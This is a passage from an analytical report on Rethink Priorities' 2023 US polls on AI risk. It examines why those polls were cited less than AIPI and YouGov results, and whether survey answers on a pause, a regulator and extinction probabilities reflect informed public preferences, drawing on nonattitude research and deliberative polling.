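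Dreksler and colleagues also missed two of RP's most useful findings, on questions that few other polls had covered. The RP result they did cite had plenty of substitutes. On how AI compares with other global dangers, they called the research limited and out of date, and relied on a 2018 survey, a World Economic Forum panel and polls that Public First ran in early 2023. RP had asked Americans in April 2023 which of five dangers was most likely to cause extinction, and AI came last. They also complained that too few studies looked at whether concern about AI affects people from day to day, which RP had asked about in both of its 2023 polls.

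### Polls that entered policy debates

In its published 2023 questions, RP asked about a pause and a regulator in general terms. Other pollsters tied their questions more closely to decisions politicians were making. In July 2023, Ipsos asked about the voluntary safety commitments the White House had obtained from AI companies, and 71% agreed that Congress should make them law. In October 2023, the month President Biden signed an executive order on AI, AIPI polled voters on it and found 69% support. Dreksler and colleagues included both results in their review.

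Public Citizen, a US consumer advocacy group, later collected polls to argue against federal preemption, meaning a federal law that would stop states from enforcing their own AI rules. Its compendium includes polls from AIPI, YouGov, Pew and Gallup, but not RP. The reason may be the question RP asked rather than its reputation. RP had asked whether a *federal* agency should regulate AI, and support for that doesn't help the case for letting states enforce their own rules.

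Even groups within effective altruism did not always focus on RP's polls when they wrote about public opinion on AI. In May 2023, 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in the movement, wrote about YouGov's poll instead.

### Why RP's polls did not travel further

None of these users explained why they preferred one pollster to another, so their reasons have to be inferred. The most convincing explanation is that Rethink Priorities did not ask about particular measures. Someone testifying on a bill wants to know what voters think of that bill, and a general figure from the previous spring is a weak substitute.

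How often each group polled probably mattered as well. AIPI ran several polls in the second half of 2023, while RP's next national survey with AI questions came in mid-2024. GovAI's chapter on regulation reflects this, with six entries based on AIPI polls and one based on RP's. Dreksler and colleagues also named the lack of high-quality tracking studies, which repeat the same questions over time, as one of the main gaps in the field. RP had hoped to help fill that gap with Pulse before its funding changed.

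The size of the numbers only partly explains which polls campaigners cited. A campaigner choosing a single figure on a pause has an obvious reason to prefer YouGov's 69% to RP's 51%. But RP had the highest figure for a regulator, and there is no sign that campaigners favored it.

RP's cautious writing is another possible reason, since a result that comes with warnings about pseudo-opinions is hard to use as a slogan. The warnings could have deterred people who read the full reports, but not reporters who saw only the press release, because RP had removed the warnings from it.

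Publication on the Effective Altruism Forum looks like the weakest explanation, because Rethink Priorities also put the reports on its own website. It published the April study there as a formatted document with the disclosures that professional pollsters make. GovAI's bibliography links to the website, so academics could find the work without using the forum. A journalist who found the forum version might have taken it for a blog post, but that is a guess.

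A better explanation may be that the polls' readers had little occasion to quote them in public, even if they found them interesting. In 2023 much of the effective altruist work on AI was technical research and discreet contact with governments and companies, which was what the pause campaigner complained about. AIPI, which did want to shape public debate, commissioned its own polls.

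## What the polls can show about informed public preference

People who cite a poll in a policy debate usually want it to show an informed preference, meaning what the public would want after learning the relevant facts and hearing the main arguments. RP's 2023 respondents had about five minutes and a sentence or two of background. Whether their answers represent an informed preference depends on whether they already had opinions about AI and whether they would keep those opinions after hearing an argument about costs.

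### Answers from people without opinions

The political scientist Philip Converse gave the classic reason for doubt in the 1960s. He compared the answers that the same group of Americans gave to the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side two years later, when coin flips would have produced 10 in 20. Converse also found that people's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the 1958 answers should have been the better predictor.

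Converse concluded that respondents fell into two groups. One had firm opinions and repeated them every time. The other gave what researchers call nonattitudes, answers made up on the spot that varied at random. This model fitted almost perfectly on one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power. It fitted the other questions less well, which Converse attributed to a small number of people who were actually changing their minds. If people who answer at random match their earlier answer half the time, 13 matches among 20 people implies that six have real opinions and 14 don't.

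*Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, a 1974 paper by other researchers, reanalyzed the same data and rejected the idea that only 20 to 30% of Americans had true attitudes, partly because people can hold an attitude even if their answers vary over time. Peter Levine notes that later studies that tracked individuals over time found stable answers, apparently random ones or a mix, depending on the issue. Hardly anyone switches sides on abortion, but AI policy in 2023 was presumably more like electric power.

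When YouGov's first results appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2023, one commenter similarly objected that people will answer questions about a concept they know nothing about, but that their answers are easy to sway and don't affect how they vote. Another largely agreed, but thought the results suggested that the public would be very concerned if AI became a prominent issue. A third, speaking for RP, replied that good methods exist for polling on issues people seldom think about, but that YouGov had not made much use of them.

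One such method is to split an ambiguous question into separate ones. When YouGov asked how concerned people were about the possibility that AI would end the human race, 46% said they were concerned. But someone who thinks this is nearly impossible might still say "very concerned" because it would be so terrible. In its own April poll, Rethink Priorities asked separately how much people worried about extinction and how likely they thought it was, and respondents expressed much less alarm on both questions. People with no opinion may still answer a clearer question, which is why RP warned about pseudo-opinions in its own results.

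Nonattitudes could not have produced RP's majorities if they were random, because random answers pull a result towards a tie. Take its 51% to 25% on the pause, and suppose that 40% of all adults had picked one of those two answers at random. They would have added about 20 points to each side, leaving 31% against 5% from people who meant their answers. But made-up answers could inflate support for a regulator or agreement with the CAIS statement if they leaned one way, perhaps because caution sounds sensible or because people like to agree with a survey. In June, Jamie E and Moss randomised whether the agreeing or the disagreeing options came first, which stops the order from favouring one side but doesn't stop people from agreeing with a statement because it sounds responsible.

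RP's similar results in successive polls also do little to show that respondents had informed preferences, since people answering at random would produce similar totals each time. Converse's test requires asking the same people again, but RP's published comparisons are between whole samples.

### How likely people think extinction is

The answers on human extinction look the least settled. In June 2023 Jamie E and Moss asked adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They estimated that the mean answer was 26%, the median was 15% and the most common was about 1%, and that 13% of adults said there was no chance.

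One set of responses can give all three figures. If ten people answered 0, 1, 1, 1, 10, 20, 30, 50, 70 and 80, the mean would be 26.3, the median 15 and the most common answer 1. A campaigner could quote 26% and a sceptic 1% without misreporting the data. The mean depends heavily on a few high answers. If the person who said 80 had said 30, the mean would drop to 21.3, while the median would stay at 15. Jamie E and Moss advised showing the whole spread of answers, and cautioned that people who give a percentage may not grasp what it implies.

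Other ways of asking produced quite different impressions:

| Poll in 2023 | Question about extinction from AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public First, March | Chance in the next hundred years, from six options | Median 1% |
| YouGov, April | How likely, with no time limit | 17% very likely, 27% somewhat likely |
| RP, April | How likely within 10 years | 9% at least moderately likely |
| RP, April | How likely within 50 years | 22% at least moderately likely |
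| RP, June | Percentage chance by 2100 | Median 15%, mean 26% |

AI Impacts argued that people's true estimates, "insofar as they exist", must be much lower than 15%. Part of its case was Public First's median of 1%, which is lower than RP's even though Public First asked about a longer period. But Public First's multiple-choice format may have lowered the answers. According to AI Impacts' list of surveys, 1% was the third-lowest of the six options. People who see several tiny chances listed can infer that tiny answers are normal, whereas people asked for any percentage may think of 10 as a small number. It isn't obvious which format comes closer to what people believe.

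The remaining argument was that people see other threats as bigger. In Rethink Priorities' April poll, 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war, 27% for climate change, 9% for an asteroid and 8% for a pandemic. When Public First asked which of seven dangers could lead to a breakdown in civilisation, AI came last.

Ranking the causes of extinction limits the probabilities a person can consistently give them. Humanity can go extinct from only one cause, so the probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. Someone who ranks AI last of seven can therefore give it at most about 14%, and only if they think extinction is certain. If they put the total chance of extinction at 30%, they can give AI at most about 4%.

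The polls don't show that most individuals rank AI last, though. RP let people pick only one danger, and Elsey pointed out to a forum reader that AI could be the second choice of many who picked something else. Elsey also suspected that some respondents gave the answer they thought a good person on their political side should give, since Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to choose climate change. AI Impacts is probably right that 15% is too high, but the question it raised in passing, whether people hold these beliefs at all, matters more. The median can be 1% or 15% depending on how a pollster asks, so neither figure is a good basis for saying how much risk the public thinks it faces.

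### Worry and salience

Few people were thinking much about AI in 2023. Rethink Priorities estimated in April that 72% of adults worried only a little or not at all in their daily lives about its negative effects. It had no comparable figures for other issues, and most people may not worry much about nuclear war day to day either.

Open-answer surveys better measure salience, or how much an issue is on people's minds when no pollster raises it. The Existential Risk Observatory asked people to name three likely causes of human extinction by 2100, and about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI. In summer 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults a similar question. It estimated that 9% would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% for pandemics.

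The year before, 17% of Britons picked AI when YouGov showed them a list of threats. The gap is more meaningful than it looks because nearly all of RP's respondents gave three answers while YouGov's seem to have averaged about two, which should have lowered YouGov's percentages. RP offered two possible explanations. People may not think of AI until someone mentions it and then find the danger plausible, or they may think of it but worry about looking silly. If the first explanation is right, showing people a list partly creates the concern that the poll is meant to measure.

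Salience matters most in politics, where AI had almost no salience. AI Impacts reported in September 2023 that fewer than 1% of people saw AI as the most important political issue, citing Gallup, which regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. Even the AI Policy Institute conceded a year later, in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* (2024), that AI was less salient than other topics.

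AI was still not a leading answer in early 2026. *Government, immigration top Americans’ concerns* (2026), a news report on Gallup's February poll, puts government and political leadership first at 29%, followed by immigration at 20% and the economy at 11%. Inflation, national unity, the judicial system and elections (5%) came next. People can become more worried about AI, as they have since 2023, and still name something else as the country's biggest problem. The February result came before the polls of autumn 2026, so AI may have risen since.

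People can hold steady opinions on issues they rarely think about, such as food labelling. But when an issue has low salience, a politician can't assume that 70% support for a regulator will turn into votes. One forum commenter compared AI to climate change, saying that over half of young people in one survey thought humanity was doomed, yet European green parties had seen no surge in support. Dreksler and colleagues similarly warned that a person's attitude to AI doesn't tell you how they will act in daily life or in politics. Researchers have not studied this link much; in the collection of surveys that Dreksler and colleagues analysed, 88% of questions were about what people know or believe and only 7% were about behaviour.

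### Agreeing without accepting the cost

Another forum commenter compared public support for an AI pause to support for banning factory farming. Polls had found that almost half of US adults supported such a ban, though most of them evidently still buy factory-farmed products. The commenter concluded that agreeing with an idea when asked is very different from backing a specific policy, and that people who say they support an AI pause might only be agreeing with the idea.

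A reply from RP's side accepted part of this. When RP repeated the factory farming research with its own questions, support was close to 15%, so the original question had produced a misleadingly high figure even though the respondents came from a well-known survey panel. But the replication also suggested that careful questions can expose inflated support, so a high number isn't necessarily meaningless. The reply added that a ban on factory farming would take away something most respondents use, while a pause on AI would not.

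Support for a pause has been more stable across question wordings so far, with no drop comparable to the one from nearly half to 15%. However, neither RP nor YouGov told respondents what they might lose from a pause. The self-interest argument for a pause has also weakened since 2023, because more people now have something to lose if AI products stop improving.

The same reply said that questions about factory farming draw socially desirable answers, which people give to look good, and that questions about AI probably do so much less. It added that Rethink Priorities had looked into this briefly and found no evidence of such answers in either direction. That presumably refers to a check in the April poll, which asked people to guess what share of Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years, on the theory that someone embarrassed to admit a belief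 will still report honestly that others hold it. About 9% of respondents held the belief themselves, while the average guess was 18% and the median guess 13%.

If anything, these numbers are slight evidence that some people were hiding their fears, which would fit the worry about looking silly that RP later raised in Britain. But people may also overestimate how frightened others are, or struggle with an unfamiliar kind of question, and RP said its data couldn't separate these explanations. The check also covered only extinction. Someone might answer honestly about that and still say they support regulation because it seems the responsible answer, so the check is weak evidence of whether people answered honestly about the pause or the regulator.

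### Measuring an informed preference

A poll gets closer to an informed preference when it gives people balanced arguments and makes them consider the drawbacks. The Program for Public Consultation (PPC) at the University of Maryland does this in what it calls a policymaking simulation. Respondents read a briefing on the options and judge strongly stated arguments for and against each one before making a recommendation (Program for Public Consultation, 2024).

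Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports on such a simulation, which PPC ran with 1,202 adults between 30 July and 7 August 2025. Experts from each side of the debate had reviewed the material. One proposal would require AI programs that make important decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job, to pass a test by the government or an approved third party before general use. In the questionnaire, Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), respondents read five arguments for this proposal and five against. One opposing argument was that so much caution would raise prices and hold back innovation; another was that federal officials could build their own biases into the tests.

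Between 59% and 69% of respondents found each argument against the tests convincing, compared with between 77% and 84% for each argument in favour. In the end, 79% favoured the tests and 20% opposed them. Support was almost the same in PPC's 2024 survey, at 81%. Government audits of programs already in use had 78% support.

These results are the best evidence for RP's finding that most Americans want AI regulated. Respondents still favored regulation even though most of them found the case against it convincing. Support was also higher among people with postgraduate degrees (93%) than among those with a high school education or less (75%). If support came mainly from people who didn't understand the issue, one would expect the reverse.

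But the study has weaknesses. It can't show whether the briefing changed any minds, because PPC asked for opinions on the tests only afterward and had no comparison group that went without a briefing. The supporting arguments included vivid cases, such as an AI program that wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud, while the opposing arguments were mostly abstract and gave no figure for the cost. PPC also used opt-in panels, as RP did, and reported a response rate of 7.9%.

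Opponents can also help write the questions. In September 2024 AIPI polled 1,018 likely California voters on SB 1047, the AI safety bill, using questions worked out with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of AI regulation. After reading a description of the bill and a short case from each side, 62% supported it and 25% opposed it. When respondents were given the two sides' arguments and asked which they agreed with more, 54% chose the supporters and 28% the opponents. When the question also named prominent backers and critics, the split was 48% to 33%. The questions weren't identical, so the fall in the lead from 37 points to 15 isn't a clean measure of persuasion, but the lead could well shrink further in a real campaign.

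Deliberative polling goes further than either of these. James Fishkin, who directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, developed it to find out what the public "would think" if it had a better chance to consider an issue, as *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) explains. Organisers survey a representative sample, give its members balanced briefing papers, have them talk in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. A control group that takes the surveys without deliberating shows how much opinion would have changed anyway.

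Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab has now done this for AI. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes the lab's October 2025 poll on the proposals in Colorado's AI consumer law, which had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. A month later the lab brought together 503 people in the United States and India to discuss AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were wary of using agents in medicine and finance but open to it with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it. A yes-or-no poll would not have captured that condition. The lab held the forum in collaboration with companies including Meta and Microsoft, although academics and non-profits vetted the briefing papers.

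Participants in a deliberation still choose among options that the organisers wrote, as *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* points out. Taking part can also change more than their opinions. An earlier Stanford deliberation on generative AI gave participants a list of the proposals' benefits and drawbacks. By the end, the share of participants in Turkey who had used AI had risen from nearly 70% to 84%, according to Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, so the participants had more experience of AI than the public they were supposed to represent.

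None of these studies was about a pause. A fair test of one would have to specify how long it would last, who would enforce it and what might happen if other countries carried on, and offer strict safety standards as an alternative. The people behind RP's 51% were given neither these details nor that alternative.
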